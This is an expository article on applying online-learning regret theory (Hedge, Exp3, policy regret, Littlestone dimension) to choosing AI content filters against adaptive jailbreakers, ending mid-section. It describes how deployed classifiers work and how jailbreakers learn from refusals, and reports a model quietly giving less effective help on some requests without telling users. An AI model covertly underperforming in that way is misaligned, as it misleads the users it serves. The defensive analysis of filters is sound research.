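# What regret guarantees promise a content filter when jailbreakers adapt to it

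## Moderation as a repeated game

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run content filters alongside them. A filter is a classifier, often a smaller AI model, that reads a request, a response or a whole exchange and either blocks it or lets it through. It targets narrow categories of content, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. A jailbreaker tries to get prohibited output past the filter, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that succeeds. The company repeatedly changes its filters while jailbreakers change what they send.

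Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies repeated decisions like these, including those made against an opponent who reacts. Its standard results are bounds on *regret*, the decision-maker's total loss minus the loss that some other course of action would have brought. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that regret per decision shrinks towards zero. A company could in principle choose its filters with such an algorithm and quote the bound. How much the bound would mean when jailbreakers study the filter depends on the exact rules of the game.

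### What a deployed filter does

A filter first turns text into a number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to keep its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer, using a weighted sum of numbers the model computes anyway. If the score goes over a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. It refuses if the combined score is too high. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

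Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff, because a lower one catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more people with ordinary questions. For several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of everyday chatbot conversations, then measured how many jailbreaks it stopped. Anthropic has leaned further towards caution with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter then lands among requests that would have done little damage anyway. Anthropic says in a follow-up post that it can widen or narrow the margin.

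Each classifier at each threshold counts as a separate filter, so many filters are available at any moment. The *moderator* is the party that chooses which of them to run.

### Updates and replies

Moderators revise that choice when a jailbreak turns up. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a routine for doing so. The operator spots a few successful jailbreaks, and a language model writes many more in the same style. The operator retrains the filter on these together with ordinary requests, then resets the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, because careful review may be too slow or too costly to run live. They also tested each retrained filter on altered versions of the attacks, because they expected jailbreakers to modify blocked methods.

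In the summer of 2026, Anthropic made one of Fable 5's filters stricter and another looser. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way round the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. In August, the company loosened the biology filter, which at launch had blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, cutting these blocks by about 85%.

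Jailbreakers learn from refusals. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) say that jailbreak methods that use the model's earlier responses to guide the next attempt are among the most powerful, and they propose a defence that updates itself during an attack. Hiding refusals would deprive jailbreakers of some of this information. Anthropic tried this for one category, requests about developing frontier language models, by having Fable 5 at first give less effective help without notifying the user. The company dropped the practice after an outcry. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog post, included the line "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

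Because of this back-and-forth, a filter's accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how well it will work in deployment. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that the usual statistical guarantees assume new data from the same source as the training data, and that they no longer hold when a deployed algorithm changes its own environment. Seldin gives spammers as an example of opponents who change the data on purpose. Online learning can drop the same-source assumption and treat the exchange as a game.

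### The rules

The moderator has K filters to choose from and plays T rounds against "the jailbreaker", who stands for all jailbreakers together. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, use, each round runs as follows:

1. The jailbreaker settles on an attack, which fixes the loss that each of the K filters would suffer in this round.
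2. The moderator gives each filter a probability and draws one at random.
3. The moderator suffers the loss of the filter that came up.
4. The moderator observes something about the losses and uses it to set the next probabilities.

The jailbreaker may know the moderator's algorithm and every earlier filter, but not the outcome of the current draw. The moderator draws the filter at random because a jailbreaker who knew a deterministic rule could always predict the next filter and prepare an attack that it misses.

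The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that adds up missed jailbreaks and wrongly blocked legitimate requests. The theory doesn't specify how many wrongly blocked requests are as bad as one missed jailbreak, so the moderator has to decide. The usual proofs also need a largest possible loss, which here is 1. If the moderator sets 1 to mean the worst imaginable misuse, everyday losses will all be very close to zero.

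A round can be one request or one filter update, and the choice affects how useful a regret guarantee is. A popular service quickly handles a million requests, but a company that retrains monthly makes only twelve updates a year, too few for a guarantee about long-run averages to be very useful.

Let Xₜ be the filter that runs in round t. The moderator's loss in that round is fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ), a function of the current filter and possibly of all the earlier ones, and the total loss is the sum over the T rounds. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' setup, the jailbreaker chooses all the functions f₁, …, f_T before the game begins. The jailbreaker loses nothing by choosing in advance, because each function can already contain a reply to every possible history of filters.

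### How far back the jailbreaker reacts

The theory's word for the jailbreaker is the *adversary*, and results differ sharply according to how much of the past its losses depend on.

An *oblivious* adversary ignores the moderator's past choices, so fₜ depends on Xₜ alone. For example, a jailbreaker is oblivious if they submit a prepared list of prompts in a fixed order regardless of how the filter responds.

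With an *m-memory-bounded* adversary, the loss depends on the current filter and the m filters before it. For example, a jailbreaker who each day sends prompts that yesterday's filter would have missed has m = 1.

An *adaptive* adversary may use the entire history, like a group that has logged every refusal since launch and plans its attacks from the whole log.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, put all of these on one scale, from memory 0 for the oblivious adversary to unlimited memory for the adaptive one. The term "memory" is slightly misleading, because the number m measures how long a choice of filter keeps affecting the losses, which need not match how well anyone keeps records.

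The reaction doesn't have to be hostile, either. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) illustrates adaptive adversaries mostly with ordinary customers, such as users who gradually get used to a website's new layout and come to dislike the old one. Similarly, a filter that turns biologists away for a month may drive some of them to another provider, leaving fewer legitimate biology requests in later rounds for any filter to block. Mathematically, these users are part of the adversary because they help determine the losses.

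### What the moderator sees

With *full-information* feedback, the moderator learns after each round the loss each of the K filters would have incurred. A moderator can approximate this by storing the day's exchanges, having reviewers label them, and running all K filters on them overnight.

With *bandit* feedback, the moderator learns only the loss of the filter that ran. For example, a moderator might get a daily count of complaints and confirmed misuse under the live filter but have no stored traffic on which to test the others. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. Real moderators often have less information than either kind of feedback provides, since they may never learn of a jailbreak the filter missed.

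Even with full information, the moderator cannot know what jailbreakers would have sent today if a different filter had been running since January. In the notation above, the moderator sees fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, x) for every filter x, which is today's loss if only today's filter had been different. Stored traffic cannot supply the missing information, because it came from people who were reacting to the filters that actually ran.

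### A running example

Suppose that attacks come in two families. Filter 1 misses every attack from family 1 and stops every attack from family 2, and Filter 2 does the reverse. Each miss costs 1. Neither filter on its own bothers legitimate users. The moderator can also run both filters together, which misses nothing but blocks enough legitimate requests to cost 0.3 in every round, whatever the jailbreaker does. That gives K = 3 options:

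| Moderator runs | Loss if the attack is from family 1 | Loss if the attack is from family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both filters | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the bottom row resembles the broad biology filter Anthropic used when it launched Fable 5. The company accepted steady disruption to legitimate users in return for fewer misses.

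### Hedge

The best-known algorithm for the full-information game is Hedge, a form of "multiplicative weights". The survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits it to Freund and Schapire in 1997 and describes it as a direct generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's earlier weighted majority algorithm. The moderator keeps one weight for each filter and shrinks a filter's weight in proportion to how badly it would have done. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives these steps:

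1. Start every filter with weight 1.
2. Draw a filter at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. Once the round's losses are known, multiply each filter's weight by e^(−ε × its loss), where ε is a small positive number, the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2.

Take ε = 0.5 and the three options in the table. At the start each has weight 1 and therefore probability one third. The jailbreaker sends an attack from family 1, so the losses are 1, 0 and 0.3. The weight of Filter 1 falls to e^(−0.5), about 0.607. Filter 2 lost nothing and keeps its weight of 1. The weight of the combined option falls to e^(−0.15), about 0.861. The weights now sum to 2.467, and dividing by that sum gives the probabilities for the next round:

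| Option | Loss | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.246 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |
| Both filters | 0.3 | 0.861 | 0.349 |

The update is the same whichever filter ran. It uses all three losses, so Hedge needs full information; under bandit feedback, the moderator needs a related algorithm such as Exp3. No filter's weight ever reaches zero, so a filter that has done badly for a long time can still regain weight if the attacks change.

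A learning rate of 0.5 is large, but it makes the movement easy to see. Seldin sets the rate at √(2 ln K / T), which is about 0.047 for three options and 1,000 rounds. At that rate, the same attack would shift the probabilities only to 0.325, 0.340 and 0.335. Such a small shift is appropriate because a single attack is weak evidence about the next thousand. Anthropic's own accounts of its 2026 updates describe a much less mechanical process, in which staff retrain a classifier after a report or a round of expert advice. Hedge is an idealised version of that work, simple enough to prove theorems about.

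### Compared with what?

Regret compares the moderator's losses with what they would have been under a different filter, and when jailbreakers adapt, there is more than one way to make that comparison. Suppose Filter 1 ran for a month and jailbreakers settled on the attacks that it misses. We can ask how Filter 2 would have done against those same attacks, or how it would have done if it had been live all month and jailbreakers had looked for its weaknesses instead. The two answers may differ greatly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that, in general, option 2 can look consistently much better while the algorithm plays option 1, yet option 1 might have been better if the algorithm had always played option 2.

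Most of the literature uses the first comparison. Arora and colleagues call it a "peculiar situation", in which the adversary reacts to the player's actual choices while the player secretly makes different ones. A moderator told that a filter-choosing algorithm has no regret therefore has to ask which alternative history the bound uses for comparison.

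## Standard regret and what it secures against an adaptive attacker

*Standard regret*, which the literature calls external regret, is the moderator's total loss minus that of the best single filter on the attacks that actually came. In the notation of the previous section, it equals

Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, x),

where both sums run over the T rounds. In the second sum, x replaces only the current filter. The earlier filters X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, to which jailbreakers were reacting, stay as they were.

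No algorithm can guarantee a loss close to that of choosing the best filter in each round. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour describe an adversary who assigns a loss of 0 to the filter least likely to run and a loss of 1 to all the others. With ten filters, the moderator's expected loss is then at least 0.9 per round, while the best sequence of filters would lose nothing. Hedge can closely match a weaker benchmark, a single filter used in every round.

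### The bound for Hedge

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006) proves that with learning rate ε, Hedge's expected regret is at most

ln K / ε + Tε / 8.

The first term is large when ε is small, because Hedge shifts weight away from bad filters slowly, and the second is large when ε is large, because single rounds change the weights too much. At ε = √(8 ln K / T) the two terms are equal, and the bound becomes √((T/2) ln K).

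The proof keeps track of the total weight W, which starts at K.

1. At the end, W is at least as large as the weight of the best filter alone, which is e^(−εL\*), where L\* is that filter's total loss. So ln W has changed by at least −εL\* − ln K.
2. In each round, an inequality due to Hoeffding limits the change in ln W to at most −ε times the moderator's expected loss, plus ε²/8. Adding up the rounds, ln W has changed by at most −ε times the moderator's total expected loss, plus Tε²/8.
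3. The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Rearranging that inequality gives the bound.

In the previous section's worked round, with ε = 0.5, the total weight W fell from 3 to 2.467, so ln W changed by −0.196. The moderator's expected loss was 0.433, so Hoeffding's upper limit on that change is −0.185, and the actual change is below it.

With ten filters and a million requests, one per round, the bound is √(500,000 × ln 10), or about 1,073. If each missed jailbreak counts as a loss of 1, a moderator can miss a thousand more jailbreaks than the best of the ten filters would have and still satisfy the bound. That is only about 0.001 per request, but the total doesn't measure how serious any one miss was. If the rounds are instead twelve monthly updates, the bound is 3.7 out of a largest possible loss of 12, which guarantees very little.

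A cleverer algorithm would not help much in general. Blum and Mansour show this with two filters and a fair coin. On heads, the first filter loses 1 and the second loses nothing, and on tails the losses are swapped. Any algorithm loses half the rounds on average, or 500,000 in a million tosses. The better filter loses only about 499,600 on average, because one side of the coin will have come up more often than the other. The algorithm's expected regret is therefore about 400, while Hedge's bound for two filters is 589. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that when K and T are both large, even the constant in the bound is the best possible.

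Hedge has a better bound when the best filter loses little. If the moderator knows in advance that the best filter will lose only L\* in total, a different learning rate lowers the regret to at most √(2L\* ln K) + ln K. If the best of ten filters loses 1,000 over the million requests, the bound is about 70 instead of 1,073. I think this figure is more relevant for a service where jailbreaks are rare, although a moderator who has to estimate L\* along the way gets a bound roughly twice as large.

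The moderator can also use a harder benchmark, the best *schedule* of filters that changes filter up to eleven times during the million requests. Hedge can treat each such schedule as a separate filter. There are about e^161 schedules, but their number enters the regret bound only through its logarithm, so the bound rises to about 8,970, or 0.009 per request.

### Why adapting does not break the bound

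The proof does not assume that the losses were fixed in advance. It also uses the fact that Hedge's probabilities depend only on the filters' past losses, not on which filters Hedge randomly picked. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that for any algorithm of this kind, a bound that holds against every fixed list of losses also holds against an adversary who reacts. In each round, a reacting adversary can at most pick the losses that are worst for the current probabilities, and some fixed list already contains those losses.

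The bound above is on expected losses, but the moderator's random draws may turn out worse than expected. With probability at least 1 − δ, this adds at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) to the regret. For the million requests and δ = 1%, that is 1,517, so the moderator can be 99% sure that the actual regret is at most about 2,590.

### The value of the game

The best argument for caring about standard regret comes from game theory. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current filter and attack, as in the running example's table, and that the table never changes. Suppose also that the game is *zero-sum*, meaning the jailbreaker gains whatever the moderator loses. The *value* of this game, V, is the lowest average loss the moderator can guarantee against any attacker by choosing filters at random with fixed probabilities.

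A moderator with no regret ends up with an average loss at or below V, whatever the jailbreaker does. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved this for a version of Hedge. They credit Hannan with an earlier algorithm that had similar properties but needed to know the whole table beforehand. Their later article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), develops the same approach and includes a variant that is optimal in a stronger sense. The proof takes four steps:

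1. Let p\* be the fixed proportions that secure V. Against any attack in the table, p\* has an expected loss of at most V.
2. Against the attacks that actually came, p\* would therefore have averaged at most V.
3. The loss of p\* is a weighted average of the individual filters' losses, so at least one filter did no worse than p\*. The best fixed filter therefore averaged at most V.
4. The moderator's average loss is the best fixed filter's average plus the regret divided by T. It is therefore at most V plus a term that shrinks to zero.

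An adaptive jailbreaker can change which attacks are on the list in step 2, but step 1 covers every attack they could put there.

In the running example, V is 0.3. The moderator can hold the loss to 0.3 by always running both filters together. The jailbreaker can keep it from going lower by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two families of attack, because Filter 1 and Filter 2 then each lose 0.5 on average and the combination still loses 0.3. Without the combined option, the moderator's best plan would be to toss a fair coin between the two filters, and V would be 0.5.

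Hedge's regret with three options and 1,000 rounds is at most 23.4. If the best fixed option has an average loss of 0.3, Hedge's expected average loss is therefore at most 0.323 after 1,000 rounds and at most 0.3007 after a million.

Always running both filters guarantees a loss of 0.3 from the first round, without any learning. Freund and Schapire give three reasons to learn anyway: the table may be unknown, it may be too large to solve, and the opponent may be less hostile than the theory assumes. For example, if 90% of attacks come from family 1, Filter 2 alone averages a loss of 0.1. Hedge gets within 0.023 of that in 1,000 rounds, while a moderator who always runs both filters still averages 0.3.

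### The filter that ran in secret

Each term in the second sum of the definition makes sense for its own round, but adding the terms up is harder to justify, because the total describes a moderator who secretly ran filter x in every round. Arora and colleagues object that this could never happen, so it is unclear why anyone should want to match that total.

An algorithm can achieve low regret either by reducing its own losses or by provoking the adversary into attacks that hurt every filter equally, so that its competitors also do badly.

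One change to the running example shows how. Suppose that whenever Filter 1 runs, jailbreakers learn something that lets them defeat every option in the next round, including both filters together. A moderator runs Filter 1 for 1,000 rounds and loses 1 in each. From the second round on, every alternative would also have lost 1 per round, so the standard regret is at most 1. Yet a moderator who had run both filters from the start would have lost only 300 in total. Policy regret, the subject of the next section, counts this difference of 700.

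Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call standard regret "clearly inadequate" for measuring performance against adaptive adversaries. They warn that papers proving regret of order √T against such adversaries are easy to misunderstand. Those results are correct, but they use the secret comparison.

### When the value guarantee answers the objection

In a zero-sum game with a fixed table, the value guarantee means that a no-regret moderator ends up doing at least as well as any fixed filter would have done against jailbreakers who had fully adapted to it. If the moderator had openly run one filter throughout, and jailbreakers had found the attack it handles worst, the average loss would have been 1 with Filter 1, 1 with Filter 2 and 0.3 with both. V can never be higher than the lowest of these numbers, because always running one filter is itself a way of choosing in fixed proportions. The secret comparison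 is only a step in the proof.

The answer fails when effects carry over from one round to the next. In the 1,000-round example, the original table has no attack that defeats both filters, so its value of 0.3 does not apply. Adding such an attack as a third column, with a loss of 1 for every option, would raise the value to 1, and the guarantee would no longer limit the loss.

It can also fail when the game is not zero-sum. *Prediction Learning and Games* uses the prisoner's dilemma to show this, and its numbers fit a story about filters. Suppose the moderator chooses between a lenient filter and a strict one, and that outside researchers who discover jailbreaks either report them or keep quiet:

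| Moderator runs | Loss if researchers report | Loss if researchers keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 1/3 | 1 |
| Strict filter | 0 | 2/3 |

The researchers report today if yesterday's filter was lenient, and keep quiet if it was strict. Whatever they do on a given day, the strict filter loses 1/3 less than the lenient one, so a no-regret moderator ends up running it almost all the time. The researchers then keep quiet, and the average loss approaches 2/3, which is the value of the game, so the guarantee holds. But always running the lenient filter would have kept the average loss to only 1/3, because these researchers gain nothing from the moderator's losses and would have kept reporting.

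Standard regret can sometimes be the better guide, however. The same textbook describes an adversary who assigns a loss of 1 to each of two actions in every round of the first half. In the second half, the action that the player had used less often has a loss of 0, and the other still has a loss of 1. A player who sticks to one action therefore loses 1 in every round, whereas a no-regret algorithm shifts to the better action and loses in only about half of them.

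### Thresholds and the limits of learning

All these results assume a finite number of filters. But a threshold on a score between 0 and 1 can take any value in that range, which makes K infinite and the Hedge bound useless, and a better proof would not fix this.

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, study a game in which the learner sees each item, classifies it, and then learns the correct label. In moderation, each item is an exchange, the moderator decides whether to block it, and each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. If nothing restricts the adversary, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the set of filters has a finite Littlestone dimension.

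The definition of the Littlestone dimension uses a branching plan of exchanges, in which each exchange depends on whether the earlier ones turned out to be harmful or harmless. A plan d exchanges deep allows 2^d sequences of harmful and harmless labels. The dimension is the largest d for which a plan exists where each sequence matches the decisions of at least one filter in the set. If there is no largest d, the dimension is infinite.

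Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because an adversary can keep halving the range of possible thresholds. The first exchange scores 0.5, and a coin toss decides whether it is harmful. If it is harmful, the correct threshold must be at or below 0.5, and the next exchange scores 0.25. If it is harmless, the threshold must be above 0.5, and the next exchange scores 0.75. This can continue for any number of rounds, and some threshold will still be right in all of them. The moderator can only guess and expects to be wrong in half the rounds, so the expected regret over T rounds is T/2. The adversary can toss all the coins in advance, so they don't need to watch the moderator.

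Restricting the moderator to a finite grid of thresholds restores the guarantee. The Littlestone dimension of K filters is at most log₂ K, so with 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds the halving plan works for at most nine exchanges. Hedge's bound over a million requests is then about 1,859. The bound grows slowly as the grid gets finer. With a threshold for each of the 4.3 billion values a 32-bit number can take, it is only 3,330.

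The grid achieves this partly by making the comparison easier. Suppose every exchange scores between 0.500 and 0.501, and about half are harmful. Each of the grid's 1,001 thresholds either blocks them all or allows them all, so it is wrong about half the time. The moderator can then make half a million mistakes with very little regret, even if a threshold between 0.500 and 0.501 would have made none.

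The alternative is to assume some limit on what the adversary can send. In Blanchard and Kpotufe's model, the adversary chooses a probability distribution from a permitted set, and the exchange is drawn at random from it. In the *smoothed* case, which earlier researchers had studied, no group of exchanges can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. Suppose the reference distribution spreads scores evenly from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.01. After 17 halvings, the remaining range is about 0.000008 wide, and the adversary can hit it with probability at most 0.0008. The adversary can therefore rarely continue the halving plan, and regret grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

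Blanchard and Kpotufe show that thresholds can be learned if and only if there is a reference distribution such that intervals with a tiny share of it can receive only a tiny share of the adversary's exchanges. The condition is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries. A similar condition, applied to scores in every direction, covers linear classifiers, which include the probe in Anthropic's filter. For both families, a single algorithm works under every set of limits on the adversary that permits learning, so the moderator doesn't need to know the limits in advance.

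A jailbreaker who can give a request any score violates the condition, but the damage depends on their share of the traffic. If they send one request in a thousand and the rest come from a fixed distribution, Blanchard and Kpotufe's upper and lower bounds imply that regret grows linearly, at a rate on the order of one per thousand requests.

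## Policy regret and why it cannot be guaranteed in general

*Policy regret* is the moderator's total loss minus what the best fixed filter would have lost had it run from the first round, with jailbreakers reacting to that filter all along. Arora and colleagues introduced the term in 2012, building on earlier work by Merhav and others on the full-information game. The formula differs from that of standard regret only in the history that comes before the alternative filter x, shown here in bold:

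| Kind of regret | Formula |
|---|---|
| Standard | Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ fₜ(**X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁**, x) |
| Policy | Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ fₜ(**x, …, x**, x) |

An oblivious adversary's losses don't depend on the bold part, so standard regret and policy regret are equal. Against an adversary who reacts, they can differ greatly. In the previous section's 1,000-round example, standard regret was at most 1 and policy regret was 700.

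No algorithm can guarantee a moderator low policy regret, the way Hedge guarantees low standard regret, unless something limits how the adversary can react.

### An adversary who never forgets

Arora and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is an adaptive adversary who makes its policy regret grow linearly with the number of rounds. The proof is short:

1. The adversary knows the algorithm, so they can pick a filter y that has some probability p > 0 of running in round 1.
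2. In round 1, every filter loses 0.
3. From round 2 on, every filter loses 1 if y ran in round 1, and every filter loses 0 if it didn't.
4. The moderator's expected loss is p(T − 1). Any other filter, used from the start, would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

The standard regret is zero, because in each round all the filters have the same loss.

Hedge starts with equal probabilities, so with ten filters p is 0.1, and over a million rounds the policy regret is about 100,000. The regret is much larger if the adversary instead forgives only the filter least likely to run first and punishes the other nine. The moderator has at most a 1/K chance of starting with the forgiven filter, so the expected policy regret is at least (1 − 1/K)(T − 1), or about 900,000. With two filters, the bound is (T − 1)/2. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026)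 proved the same figure for systems that choose between prompts or fine-tuned versions of a language model during deployment.

Full information does not help, because after each round the moderator sees only that every filter would have lost 1. The moderator made the mistake before it had any data and cannot reverse it later.

The moderator doesn't know what would have happened if it had used other filters in the past. Some of Kim and colleagues' positive results assume that after each round a company learns what every candidate would have lost if that candidate had run from the beginning. For a coding agent, engineers could approximate this by running each candidate in its own copy of the workspace, but a moderator can't copy the jailbreakers. The company could permanently assign different filters to different groups of users, but jailbreakers in one group might pass on what they learn to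 another. Against the adversary in the proof, even a company with perfect information of this kind would learn of its mistake but be unable to undo it.

### Can a moderator make a mistake like this?

The proof depends on a first choice that permanently makes every later filter perform equally badly, when a different first choice would have avoided this. Some events in moderation resemble this situation more closely than others.

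Suppose a copy of Filter 1 leaks in its first week, so jailbreakers can test prompts against it in private for as long as they like. The leak is permanent, but it mainly helps them against Filter 1, which the moderator can retire. If the moderator keeps using Filter 1, standard regret already counts the extra losses. The example fits the proof only to the extent that attacks developed on the leaked copy also defeat later filters, as they might if the company trains them all on similar data. The leak must also result from choosing Filter 1. If a leak would have happened whichever filter the moderator chose, it would have hurt the best fixed filter too, and it adds nothing to policy regret.

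Harmful output that nobody can recall looks like a better match for the proof, but only if the moderator counts a new loss in every round while copies circulate. Suppose the first filter lets through detailed help with a biological weapon, and copies spread online. No later filter can change that. If the moderator counts all the harm in the round when the filter missed the request, the loss in that round is at most 1 and the miss adds nothing to later rounds, so it doesn't make the regret linear. Counting the harm once seems more natural, but then a catastrophe and an ordinary miss may both count as 1.

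Suppose the first filter wrongly locks out some outside researchers who report jailbreaks, and they never report anything again. Every later filter then misses more attacks than it would have with their help. The added loss might be only 0.01 per request, but it is permanent. If only one of ten possible first filters would have kept the researchers' goodwill, the expected policy regret over a million requests could be about 9,000, more than eight times Hedge's bound of 1,073 on standard regret.

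If the researchers come back after a month, the proof no longer applies, and sublinear policy regret becomes possible at rates given in the next section. A delay in the adversary's response is not enough. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) cites the impossibility result and then proves a bound on standard regret, assuming that the adversary can respond only after a delay. The paper treats this delay as a limit on memory, but an adversary that reacts slowly can still remember everything. The adversary in the proof could wait 30 rounds before punishing the first choice, and policy regret would still be linear.

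### An attacker who imitates the algorithm

An adversary can also force linear policy regret on a particular algorithm without permanently penalizing it for its first choice. Arora and colleagues give an example for Exp3, a relative of Hedge for bandit feedback. The adversary runs its own copy of Exp3 on the moderator's past choices and losses, then sets each filter's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 currently assigns to it. A filter with a 70% chance of running therefore has a loss of 0.7.

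Exp3 divides each loss it observes by the filter's probability, to make up for observing rarely used filters less often. Here the loss equals the probability, so the result is always 1, and Exp3 cuts the weight of whichever filter ran by the same factor each time. Filters that run often lose weight fastest, so the probabilities drift towards equality. With two filters, each ends up with a loss of about 0.5 per round, or about 500,000 over a million rounds. The standard regret is small because both filters look equally bad.

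If the moderator had run Filter 1 throughout, the adversary's copy of Exp3 would have cut Filter 1's weight after every round and soon given it almost no probability, so Filter 1's loss per round would have shrunk too. In the simplest version of Exp3, with a learning rate of 0.0008, Filter 1 would have lost only about 870 over the million rounds. The policy regret is therefore more than 499,000.

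The example proves that Exp3's guarantee doesn't extend to policy regret, but it is a poor model of how people attack filters. Jailbreakers may well put most effort into the filter they expect to meet. But it is hard to imagine them leaving a filter alone after it has run every day for a year because Exp3 would have dropped it by then.

### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

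So far, policy regret has looked like the stricter standard, and one might expect that an algorithm with low policy regret would have low standard regret as well. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that this is wrong. They describe a game in which any sequence of choices with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other. The example uses payoffs instead of losses, so higher numbers are better. With the shortest memory that works, the rules are:

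| Filters on the last two days | Filter today | Payoff today |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | 1/2 |
| A, A | B | 1 |
| Anything else | A or B | 0 |

These numbers could describe the following scenario. After two days of Filter A, jailbreakers have tuned their attacks to it, so a surprise switch to Filter B stops every attack. The switch also breaks legitimate customers' software, and nothing works properly again until Filter A has run for two more days.

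Over 3,000 days, ignoring the first two, a moderator who always runs A earns 1/2 a day, or 1,500 in total. Always running B would earn nothing, so the policy regret is zero. But secretly switching to B on any of those days would have earned 1 that day. That adds up to 3,000, so the standard regret is 1,500.

A moderator who repeats the pattern A, A, B earns 1 every third day, or 1,000 in total. B is the better choice on the days it runs, and both filters earn 0 on the other days, so the standard regret is zero. But always running A would have earned 1,500, so the policy regret is 500.

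No other pattern keeps both kinds of regret low. Each use of B lowers the total reward by at least 1/2 compared with always running A, so a moderator with low policy regret must hardly ever use B, and its standard regret is then close to T/2. Standard regret grows by 1/2 whenever A runs three days in a row, so a moderator with low standard regret must almost never let that happen. It then earns a reward on at most one day in three, and its policy regret is at least about T/6.

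The paper's proof puts this last figure at T/2. The pattern A, A, B shows that this is too high, although T/6 is still linear. The main text describes a version in which repeating B is as good as repeating A. In that version, the pattern A, A, B, B has no regret of either kind, so the theorem needs the rules in the paper's supplement. The table follows those rules.

The conflict arises because standard regret includes the benefit of a surprise switch every day but omits the disruption that follows. In this game, a moderator who insisted on a proof of no standard regret would end up with a third less reward than one who never changed the filter.

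### Opponents with goals of their own

These payoffs come from an adversary with no evident purpose. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that opponents in practice usually pursue their own interests. For that case, they prove that two players in a game with a fixed table of payoffs both have low policy regret as well if they both use no-standard-regret algorithms that are *stable*. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves changes its probabilities only slightly.

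Hedge is stable because its learning rate is small. If the other player's last m moves had been different, Hedge's probabilities would differ by at most about m/√T. The proof uses this in two steps:

1. Suppose the moderator had run filter x for the last m rounds. A jailbreaker using Hedge would now be choosing attacks with almost the same probabilities, so x would face almost the same attacks as the ones that actually came.
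2. Standard regret already limits how much better x could have done against the attacks that actually came. The policy regret is therefore at most the standard regret plus a term of order m√T.

Over a million rounds with m = 10, the extra term is around 10,000, or 0.01 per round. With m = 1,000 it is around a million, the largest possible total loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem thus compares the moderator with one who had used a different filter for the last few rounds, while the usual definition of policy regret assumes the different filter was used throughout. The two comparisons are the same for an opponent with a short memory. But a jailbreaker using Hedge has weights that depend on the whole history, and a year of Filter 2 could change them far more than ten days of it.

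In a zero-sum game with a fixed payoff table, the value guarantee from the previous section fills this gap, because a no-regret jailbreaker would eventually have exploited the weakness of any fixed filter.

Individual jailbreakers probably don't behave like stable learners. In the iterative attacks that Kaneko and colleagues study, one different refusal could lead to a completely different next prompt. And when someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can adopt it the same day. The combined traffic of thousands of people working separately may change more gradually. But the theorem also assumes a fixed table, and a newly discovered jailbreak adds a column to it. The result is therefore most relevant when jailbreakers are choosing among known methods.

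### Games in which the situation changes

More recent work extends policy regret to *Markov games*. In these games, a state, such as the stage a conversation has reached, changes with both players' moves. The learner chooses a policy, a rule that gives a move for every state, and uses it for an episode of several moves, which for a moderator could be one conversation.

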